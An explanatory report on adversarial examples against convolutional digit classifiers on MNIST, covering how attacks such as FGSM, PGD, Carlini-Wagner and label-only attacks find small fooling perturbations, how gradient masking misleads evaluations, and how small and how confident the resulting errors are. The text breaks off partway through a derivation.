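# Adversarial examples on MNIST: how easily convolutional networks are fooled, and how much harder it is when they use the features people use

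## What is a convolutional digit classifier, and what counts as fooling it?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that labels an image by passing small learned filters over it and combining their outputs. Reading handwritten digits was one of the first tasks CNNs did well. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described a commercial system that used them to read several million cheques a day. Even a small CNN now labels about 99% of clean digits correctly. But most of those digits have an adversarial example, which is an image that looks almost the same and that a person would read as the same digit, but that the network labels wrongly.

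### The MNIST digits

Most research on fooling digit classifiers uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits that Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges put together in or before 1994. They took the digits from two sets released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one written by Census Bureau employees and a much harder one written by high school students. According to *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), the makers of MNIST mixed both groups of writers into a training set and a test set, resized each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and placed the box in a 28 by 28 frame with the digit's centre of gravity in the middle. Each set had 60,000 digits at first, but the makers then cut the test set to 10,000, possibly because the computers of the time were too slow for more.

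A classifier receives each image as 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values. Experimenters usually rescale these to run from 0 (background) to 1 (full ink) and display the digits as white strokes on black. Most values are at or near 0 or 1. NIST's scans were pure black and white, and resizing the digits introduced greys at the edges of strokes. The classifier's task is to sort the images into ten classes, 0 to 9.

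### From pixels to a label

*Simple MNIST convnet* (fchollet, 2015), a teaching example for the software library Keras, classifies about 99 percent of the test digits correctly. Its network is small enough that one can follow a single image, such as a handwritten 7, through it.

The first layer of the network is convolutional and has 32 filters, each a 3 by 3 grid of weights. The network lays a filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each of the nine pixels by the weight that covers it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats this until it has covered the image. The filter fits in 26 by 26 positions, so each filter produces a 26 by 26 map of numbers, which are high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. One filter might respond to the horizontal bar of the 7 and another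 to its slanted stem.

The network then pools each map by dividing it into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeping only the largest number in each, which leaves a map of 13 by 13. Pooling makes the network somewhat tolerant of untidy handwriting, because shifting a stroke by one pixel often leaves the pooled value unchanged. A second convolution applies 64 filters. Each filter spans all 32 maps, so it can respond to combinations of features, such as a bar that meets a stem. Another pooling step leaves 64 maps of 5 by 5, or 1,600 numbers.

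The network computes ten class scores from these 1,600 features. Each score is a weighted sum of all the features plus a constant, with a separate set of weights for each class. The lecture slides *Example CNN ConvNet* describe a network of this design with 34,826 weights and constants, 16,010 of them in this last step.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z₀ to z₉ are the scores, the probability of class k is

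e^(z_k) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₉)).

Suppose the 7 gets a score of 9 for "7", 4 for "2", 3 for "9" and 0 for everything else. Softmax then gives "7" a probability of 99 percent. The network's label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If a small change to the pixels lowers the score for "7" by three points and raises the score for "2" by three, the label becomes "2", with a confidence of 72 percent. Softmax compares the ten scores only with one another and has no option for "none of these", so high confidence means only that one class scored well above the other nine.

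Training starts with random weights, runs labelled digits through the network, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that raises the probability of the correct label. In this report, a standard CNN is one trained only on clean images, with no defence.

### What counts as fooling it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model mislabels it, while a person would still give it the original label. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. The definition refers to a person because people decide which digit an image shows. If an attacker erases the bar of a 7 and leaves a plain stroke, a network that labels the image "1" has made no mistake.

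Asking people about every altered image would be slow and costly, so researchers assume that a change too small to notice does not normally change the class of the object. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a property of vision problems in general. The assumption lets researchers limit the size of the change instead of asking people to judge each image. This limit is called the budget, written ε, and any wrong label that an attacker gets within it counts as a success. The assumption can fail because some small changes do alter the digit that people read, and how often it fails depends on how one measures "small".

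Each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, and the network divides that space into ten regions, one per label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top label switches from one class to another. In the example above, it lies where the scores for "7" and "2" are equal. Fooling the network means changing an image so that it crosses the boundary but still looks like the same digit.

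### Three ways to measure a change

Most papers measure the change to an image with one of three distances. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that change. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel.

Two different perturbations of the same digit can have similar L2 distances. Changing every pixel by 0.1 looks like a faint haze over the whole frame and has an L2 distance of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. Turning nine black pixels white has an L2 distance of √9 = 3.

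| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Nine pixels from black to white | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The two changes are nearly equal in L2. The nine white pixels are ten times as large a change as the haze in L∞, while the haze is 87 times as large in L0. None of the three measures matches human perception closely. Nine white pixels look like specks of dust when scattered over the background, but they could close the gap in an open loop if grouped together.

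A network can also be robust under one distance measure but not another. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested a CNN that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it still labelled 64 percent of the test digits correctly, while a standard CNN got none right. Rounding helps because MNIST pixels are nearly binary, so a black pixel that an attacker brightens to 0.3 rounds back to black. When changes were instead limited to an L2 distance of 1.5, the rounding network got 3 percent right and the standard network 8 percent. That limit allows a change of 0.5 to each of nine pixels, which is enough to bring a black pixel to the rounding threshold. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little without the distance measure and the limit used.

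### How the phenomenon came to light

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before anyone did it to deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping the message readable.

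Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced handwritten digits to this research in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files, and they used MNIST to make the attack visible. They trained a linear support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than a CNN, on 100 digits to tell 3s from 7s. Then they altered a 3 step by step, each time in the direction that most reduced the classifier's score for "3". They allowed a total change equal to turning about twenty pixels from black to white. The classifier eventually labelled the image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. When they added a term that pulled the image towards real 7s, the result looked like a blend of the two digits, and it is much less clear how a person should label it.

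Szegedy and colleagues, also in 2013, named adversarial examples and brought them to wide attention. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. The MNIST models they attacked were not convolutional, although their paper is often remembered as the discovery that CNNs misread MNIST digits. Their convolutional results came from AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs. They said only that these results gave them reason to expect similar behaviour from CNNs in general, which later work confirmed for digits.

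In the same paper, random noise with an L2 length of about 2.8 caused no errors on the training digits in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Perturbations designed for that network averaged only about 1.6 in length but made it mislabel every digit. The errors therefore depended far more on the direction of the change than on its size, and can't be explained by a general weakness with noisy images.

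### Accuracy and robust accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues found it puzzling that a network could do so well on new digits and still fail on images so close to them. Distinguishing test accuracy from robust accuracy resolves much of the apparent contradiction. Test accuracy is the share of test images x that the network f labels correctly, meaning that f(x) = y, where y is the true label. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation r of size ε or less, meaning that f(x + r) = y for all such r. A single error within that range makes the image count as a failure, even if the network labels the original correctly. Adversarial examples can lie next to almost every digit in an ordinary test set and still be so rare that no such set contains one.

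The standard CNN that Schott and colleagues tested had a test accuracy of 99.1 percent, but its robust accuracy was 8 percent at an L2 budget of 1.5, 19 percent when the attacker could change twelve pixels, and 0 percent at an L∞ budget of 0.3.

The 99 percent figure is slightly flattering, but it is a fair account of how the network does on ordinary digits it has never seen. Researchers have tuned their methods on the same 10,000 test digits for decades, so Yadav and Bottou checked whether the results hold on the 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST left out, which they had reconstructed. A version of LeNet-5, a classic CNN of the 1990s, got 0.82 percent of the usual test digits wrong and 1.08 percent of the reconstructed ones. Neither error rate measures how the network does against an opponent who alters the images. Biggio and Roli add that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse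 as the permitted perturbation grows, so the one that is more accurate on clean images can end up less robust.

Robust accuracy is also harder to measure. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice it means the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, and a better attack can only lower it. Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem early, when their attack on the PDF files stalled in regions where the neural network's output was almost flat. This made neural networks at first seem much safer than support vector machines. A certified result avoids the problem with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, though usually only for small budgets.

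The choice of budget can also change which network looks more robust. In tests by Schott and colleagues, one defended network beat another at an L∞ budget of 0.3, but at 0.35 the second would have been well ahead. They therefore preferred to report the median adversarial distance, which is the perturbation size at which half of the test images are misclassified. For each image, they took the smallest perturbation that succeeded across all attacks, counting it as zero if the network already mislabeled the image and infinite if no attack succeeded. The median doesn't depend on a budget, but it hides the weakest images, since a network with a high median may still misclassify many digits after a tiny change.

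MNIST suits this kind of measurement. The images are small, so running dozens of attacks on thousands of them takes little compute, and anyone can look at an altered digit and judge whether it is still a 7. Networks classify unaltered digits almost perfectly, so nearly all their errors under attack are caused by the attack. The experiments are also easy to repeat, and *AdversariaLib* (2016), an open-source library for testing classifiers under attack, included a ready-made script for the demonstration with the 3 and the 7. In 2018, Schott and colleagues disputed many researchers' view that MNIST is too easy to be interesting. They would consider it solved once a network had at least 99 percent accuracy and its adversarial examples looked, to a person, as if they could belong to either class.

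## How are the smallest fooling changes found?

Most attacks work out a direction in which the network's answer gets worse and move the image that way, because there are too many possible changes to try them all. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only go up or down by one fixed amount, there would be 2^784 combinations, a number with 237 digits. Some attacks accept any change within a fixed size limit that produces a wrong label, while others look for the smallest change that does.

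### The gradient of the loss

Attacking a network uses the same calculation as training it. Both start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is about a labelled image. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. In the earlier example, softmax gave the handwritten 7 a 99 percent probability of being a "7", so the loss was 0.01. The small change that lowered the score for "7" and raised the score for "2" reduced that probability to 26 percent and increased the loss to 1.33.

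The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Training computes one slope per weight, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases while the image stays fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes one slope per pixel. A slope of 2 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, and a slope of −2 means that darkening it by the same amount does. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, finds all 784 pixel slopes in one backward pass through the network. Researchers call this a white-box attack because it requires the network's weights.

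### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the simplest gradient attack from a linear classifier. Suppose the score for "7" is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b.

A perturbation r changes this score by w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇₈₄r₇₈₄. Under an L∞ budget, no single rᵢ may be larger than ε in either direction. The terms are independent of one another, so the attacker can make each as negative as possible on its own. If wᵢ is positive, the best choice is rᵢ = −ε, and if wᵢ is negative, it is rᵢ = +ε. Either way the term equals −ε|wᵢ|, and the score falls by

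ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|).

No other perturbation within the budget lowers it further.

Suppose all 784 weights have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 0.1 per pixel. If the attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, the score falls by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784. If the attacker picks each direction at random instead, every term is either +0.001 or −0.001 and most of them cancel, so the typical shift is √784 × 0.001 = 0.028. The first perturbation moves the score 28 times as far, although both change every pixel by 0.1. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be 224 for a greyscale image of 224 by 224. Goodfellow and colleagues give this cancellation as the reason random noise has so little effect.

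The example ignores the limits on brightness. Most MNIST pixels are black and cannot get darker, so an attacker cannot use the ones that would need darkening.

A CNN's scores are not weighted sums of the pixels, but close to a given image they behave much like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore compute the gradient of the loss J once and take a single step:

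r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. The attacker adds the step to increase the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the step is exactly the most damaging perturbation the budget allows. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent, which rose to 99 percent after a step of 0.25, although people can still read digits altered by that much. A step of the same size made a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, mislabel 89 percent of the test digits.

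For networks with several layers, the step is only an approximation. As the pixels change, some filter outputs that were zero become positive and others drop to zero, which changes the slopes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, so the first gradient becomes unreliable faster along the attack's path.

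### Projected gradient descent

The natural remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), in detail on MNIST. With an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting image within the budget around the original digit.
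2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the edge of its permitted range, and any pixel below 0 or above 1 returns to the nearest valid brightness.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times, then restart from another random image.

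In symbols, each round computes

x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x_k, y))),

where Π is the projection. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel with an original brightness of 0.2 may then range from 0 to 0.5. If it has reached 0.5 and the next step would raise it to 0.51, the projection puts it back to 0.5. With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

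PGD's advantage over single-step FGSM depends on the budget. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a teaching study, ran both attacks on a small standard CNN with 98.6 percent accuracy on clean digits. At a budget of 0.02, the attacks had nearly the same effect, presumably because the network is close to linear over so short a distance. Accuracy was 97.7 percent under FGSM and 97.6 percent under PGD. At 0.15, accuracy fell to 60 percent under FGSM and 32 percent under PGD.

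Restarts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a search that only climbs will stop at whichever one it reaches. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several digits. The peaks lay far apart but were of similar height. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher ones. Even so, extra steps and restarts made a clear difference to the measured accuracy of a network that they had trained to resist attacks:

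| Attack, with a budget of 0.3 | Digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Testing this network with FGSM alone would have put its error rate under attack at 4.4 percent, less than half the 10.7 percent that the most thorough search found.

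### Searching for the shortest change

PGD looks for a wrong label within a budget that someone has chosen. To find the smallest change that works, an attacker has to make the size of the perturbation part of the search. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 by minimising a weighted sum of the squared length of the perturbation and the loss for the wrong label they wanted. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven ways of writing the second part and settled on a version that uses the class scores before softmax. Their L2 attack minimises

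‖r‖² + c · f(x + r), where f(x′) = max(max_(i≠t) Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ).

Z_i is the score for class i, and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second term is positive as long as some other class outscores the target. In the earlier example, "7" had a score of 9 and "2" a score of 4, so f starts at 5 for the target "2" and reaches 0 at the decision boundary. If κ is 0, f cannot go below 0, so past the boundary the search can improve only by shortening the perturbation.

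The constant κ is a confidence margin. With κ = 3, the search favors changes that widen the lead of "2" until it is three points ahead of every other class. That lead gives "2" a confidence of about 95 percent if "7" is the only serious rival. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that a result found with κ = 0 is so close to the boundary that another slight change may restore the correct label. A larger margin makes the wrong label more stable but requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner also used large margins to make adversarial examples on one network that fool another.

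The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the digit barely changes and the network still labels it correctly, and if c is too large, the search crosses the boundary but does little to keep the change short. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to look for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values and running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep every brightness between 0 and 1, they write the altered pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and search over v, which can take any value.

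The best choice of f gave perturbations about a third as long as the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss used in earlier attacks. Near a clean digit, the network's confidence is so close to 100 percent that the slope of a softmax probability is almost zero, but the slope is steep near the boundary, so no single value of c suits both regions. The scores change almost linearly between these regions, so an f based on them can use one value of c for the whole search.

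For the L0 distance, Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they restore the pixel whose change contributed least and keep it fixed from then on, stopping when the attack fails with the remaining pixels. For L∞, they penalise only changes above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever the changes to all pixels are below it.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, is a faster way to find a short L2 perturbation when any wrong label will do. It treats the network as linear around the current image, so the distance to each decision boundary is the gap between the two labels' scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. If "7" leads "2" by five points and the gradient of the gap has a length of 2.5, the boundary is at a distance of 2. DeepFool steps towards the nearest of the nine boundaries and repeats the process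 from the new image until the label changes. On MNIST, the slower attack by Carlini and Wagner found perturbations about a third shorter.

### Attacks that use only the label

An attacker often has no access to the weights. If the model reports its class probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and comparing the results. The attacker can also compute a perturbation on a substitute network and try it on the real one. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that the predicted label alone is enough.

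The Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already mislabels and moves it closer to the original digit. The starting image can be pure noise, as long as the model gives it a label other than the digit's own. In each round, the attack first takes a small random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack then takes a small step towards the original. It keeps a step only if the label remains wrong, so the image moves along the decision boundary and gradually approaches the digit.

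The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. Over a short distance, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. It stops when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing. On MNIST, its median perturbation was about 28 percent longer than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack and slightly shorter than DeepFool's, although both of those use gradients.

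This search takes many queries to the model, and later work has tried to reduce the number. *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that compares two candidate directions at the same approximate distance from the original. If only one of them fools the model at that distance, that direction is better, and the attacker does not have to find the exact boundary along either, which would take more queries.

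Schott and colleagues designed a label-only attack for the L0 distance, the Pointwise Attack. It adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully white or fully black, until the model mislabels the digit. It then goes through the changed pixels one at a time, restoring each to its original value if the label stays wrong, and repeats this until it cannot restore any more. At that point, restoring any single pixel that is still changed would correct the label. A different, smaller set of pixels might also have worked, but the attack has no way to find it.

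### Failed attacks and hidden gradients

Each of these attacks gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest fooling perturbation and on robust accuracy. If an attack fools a network with a perturbation of length 1.5, the smallest fooling perturbation is no longer than 1.5, but the search may have missed a shorter one.

The upper bound can be far too high if adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't lead the search to them, a problem called gradient masking. The best-known case on digits is defensive distillation, proposed by Papernot and colleagues. They trained one network with its scores divided by 100 before softmax, then trained a second network, with the same division, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. In use, the second network runs without the division. In their tests on MNIST, this cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5 percent.

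Carlini and Wagner traced the improvement to rounding. To compensate for the division, the second network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large as usual, so a gap of five points becomes 500. Softmax then gives the lower-scoring class a probability of around e^(−500), or 10^(−217). Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero and usually does the same to the gradient, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores rather than the probabilities. It succeeded on every digit they tried, with perturbations on average only a quarter longer than for an undefended network. FGSM still failed after they corrected for the inflated scores, and they could not explain why.

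*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of the nine defences it examined relied on masked gradients. All nine came from papers accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference, and were said to withstand white-box attacks, though without a proof. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

They found three causes and a way around each. Some defences include an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker can run the network as usual but replace that operation with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Schott and colleagues used a version of this method against the CNN that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it, and the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Others run the image through such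 a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes, and the attacker can often rewrite the problem to avoid the chain.

These remedies all require an attack designed for the specific defence. When Hummel and colleagues rounded their PGD images to 16 levels of brightness, accuracy at a budget of 0.15 rose from 32 to 47 percent. But they computed the attack on the network without the rounding, so the gain applies only against an attacker who does not know about the rounding. They present the result as an illustration, not as evidence of strong protection.

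Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of masked gradients: a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps, an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them, random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, a larger budget does not let more attacks succeed, and an unlimited budget does not let all of them succeed. On MNIST, every attack should already succeed at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every pixel the same grey and erase the digit. As Mądry and colleagues pointed out, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban nevertheless reported 70 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.7 in 2015, after testing their network only with FGSM.

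### Combining attacks

Even researchers who follow published guidelines can choose or tune their attacks badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- The first is a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, each time returning to the best image so far. It climbs the cross-entropy loss.
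- The second uses the same step rule but follows the gap between the correct class and a rival, divided by another gap between scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated scores of the kind that distillation produces do not hide the gradient.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation and, like DeepFool, approximates the decision boundary as flat.
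- The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

The network counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of the networks, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Nine of the networks were MNIST defences, tested at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The robust accuracy of one of these, by Taghanaki and colleagues, fell from a reported 64 percent to zero. The first attack alone would have lowered it to 30.5 percent.

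On all nine defended digit networks, Square Attack did at least as well as each of the three attacks that use gradients. By the symptoms listed above, this suggests that gradients are somewhat misleading even in digit networks that largely withstand attack. The result also limits what the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues can guarantee, since the conjecture covered only attacks that rely on gradients. On their MNIST network, the two PGD variants left 90.6 percent of the digits correctly labelled, and Square Attack left 88.6 percent.

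Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example. The public leaderboard RobustBench also treats AutoAttack as a minimum. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defences and listed two figures for each: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack. Where the second figure is lower, another attack has found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

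## How small are the changes, and how confident are the wrong answers?

The smallest changes that fool an ordinary CNN are hard to see, but they produce wrong answers with low confidence. A high-confidence wrong answer requires a larger change.

### The smallest changes to a standard CNN

Schott and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would fool their standard CNN, which has four convolutional layers. Their attacks used the exact gradient, gradients estimated from the network's outputs, perturbations computed on a substitute network, the predicted label alone, or random noise. The median distance from an image to the closest adversarial example they found was 1.1 in L2, 0.08 in L∞ and nine pixels in L0.

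An L∞ distance of 0.08 is about 20 of the 255 steps between black and white. An L2 distance of 1.1 is the same as changing every pixel by 0.04, or turning slightly more than one pixel from black to white. Nine pixels are about one percent of the image. The three figures come from separate searches, so a single altered digit may not match all of them. Schott and colleagues describe the smallest L2 changes as almost imperceptible. Nine altered pixels are easier to spot, because each can change from black to white.

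The main L2 attacks gave largely similar results. Repeated gradient steps and perturbations from a substitute network both had a median distance of 1.1, while DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, had 1.2. If the network's gradients had been misleading, the Boundary Attack should have found clearly smaller changes than the others. The true median is therefore probably close to 1.1, although any distance an attack finds is only an upper bound, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also points out. Combining the attacks still helped, because different attacks worked best on different digits. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the best single attack left 13 percent of the digits correctly labelled, and all of them together left 8 percent.

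The visibility of a change depends on more than its size. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, measured how similar altered digits were to their originals by aligning each pair and comparing brightness, contrast and structure. They tested FGSM against a variant that changes each pixel in proportion to its slope. FGSM had the smaller L∞ distances, but its images scored as less similar to the originals because it changes almost the whole frame, including the background. In one example, the variant made LeNet label a 9 as a 4 without changing any pixel by more than 22 of the 255 steps, or 0.09.

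### What the median hides

Both the most robust images and the weakest can be far from the median. On the CNN that Schott and colleagues tested, the median number of pixels that had to change to cause an error was nine, but 19 percent of the digits withstood every change of up to twelve pixels.

Two attacks can also have the same median and very different failure rates. Repeated gradient steps had a median L∞ distance of 0.08 with both exact and estimated gradients. But at a budget of 0.3, the attack with exact gradients fooled the network on every digit, while the one with estimated gradients left 37 percent correctly labelled.

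A curve of accuracy against perturbation size shows the whole spread. Hummel and colleagues measured several points on such a curve in 2026, using a small CNN that they had trained for only two passes through the data:

| L∞ budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
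| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

Interpolating between the rows gives an accuracy of 50 percent at a budget of about 0.17 under FGSM and 0.13 under PGD. On the CNN of Schott and colleagues, the median budget needed to fool the network with FGSM alone was 0.10, so by this measure the newer network is harder to fool. At a budget of 0.3, though, the newer network does worse under FGSM, labelling 1.7 percent of the digits correctly compared with 4 percent for the older one.

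### How much larger random noise has to be

Random noise fools the same network only when it is nearly five times as large as the smallest perturbation that attacks find. Schott and colleagues tested Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, and salt-and-pepper noise:

| Distance | Median over all attacks | Median for random noise |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.1 | 5.2 (Gaussian) |
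| L0 | 9 pixels | 44 pixels (salt-and-pepper) |

At an L2 budget of 1.5, Gaussian noise left 96 percent of the digits correctly labelled.

The measured ratio is much smaller than the 28 to 1 in the earlier linear example. This is presumably because noise can cross any of nine decision boundaries, and because such a long step takes the image out of the region where the network is nearly linear.

Mild random distortions don't cause many errors either. Rozsa and colleagues produced a million new digits by adding noise to existing ones and slightly shifting, rotating or stretching them. Three LeNets mislabelled about 2.2 percent of the new digits.

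*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the distance from images to the decision boundary on several MNIST models. The distance was shortest in adversarial directions, longer in directions that lead from one class to another, and longest in random directions. An attack can therefore get a 7 misclassified with a smaller change than it would take to move the image straight towards a real 2, while random noise would have to be larger than either.

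### How many directions lead to an error

The nearest point on the boundary gives only one way of fooling the network. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for other, independent ways. They searched for the shortest perturbation that produces any wrong label, then for the shortest one orthogonal to the first, then for the shortest one orthogonal to both, and so on. Two perturbations are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero. This rule prevents the search from repeatedly finding slight variations of the same perturbation. Every altered image also had to keep its brightness values between 0 and 1.

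The researchers ran the search on 500 MNIST digits and on 100 images from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 percent of the digits. It found 50 for every photograph, but the researchers stopped it at 50, so the true number may be much higher.

Digits also require longer perturbations. The next table gives the accuracy when the attacker may use only one of these directions, up to a fixed L2 length. Both networks were trained on clean images only.

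| Direction used | MNIST, length 2 | CIFAR-10, length 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Third | 47.9% | 5.7% |
| Fifth | 83.5% | 7.6% |
| Tenth | 93.6% | 10.5% |

In the nearest direction, a change to an MNIST digit must be eight times as long as a change to a CIFAR-10 photograph to have the same effect, even though the photograph has about four times as many brightness values over which to spread the change. Further directions also become much less effective on digits. At a length where changes in the first direction fool the network on nearly every photograph, changes in the tenth still fool it on most. A typical digit has only two or three directions in which a change of length 2 or less fools the network. Paiton and colleagues call their MNIST results largely consistent with those on photographs, but their finding that the boundary stays close in many directions is much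 weaker for digits.

They think the search was harder on MNIST because the pixels are so close to the limits of the allowed range, which rules out many perturbations that would work on a grey photograph. Most of the fooling images they found for digits lay in a thin region between the decision boundary and the edge of the allowed range. When they combined the first six directions for a digit at random, the boundary lay outside that range about 90 percent of the time. The count of fewer than 30 therefore partly reflects the black-and-white format of the digits and the difficulty of the search.

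An earlier estimate, made by another method, was similar. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) says that adversarial examples on MNIST span about 25 dimensions, citing the 2017 study of transferable examples. Paiton and colleagues dispute that study's method because it built a set of orthogonal perturbations and then clipped brightness to between 0 and 1, which changes the angles between them. When they repeated this step on 100 digits, no pair of perturbations was still exactly orthogonal.

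The distance depends more on the digit than on the random start of training. Paiton and colleagues trained the MNIST networks from five random starts, and the distance for a given digit varied less across the five networks than distances varied across digits within one network.

### Why the smallest change gives a weak wrong answer

The smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image cannot also make it highly confident in the wrong answer, although descriptions of adversarial examples often pair tiny changes with high confidence. At the decision boundary, the top two classes have equal scores, so neither can have a probability above 50 percent. Just past the boundary, the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the right one.

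A simple model shows how much farther an attacker has to go. Suppose only two classes matter, "7" and "2", and let g be the score for "7" minus the score for "2". Softmax then gives "7" a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

A confidence of 99 percent corresponds to a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. Suppose also that the gap shrinks in a straight line as the image moves towards the boundary, which lies at a distance d. If the gap starts at g₀, then after a distance t it is

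g = g₀(1 − t/d).

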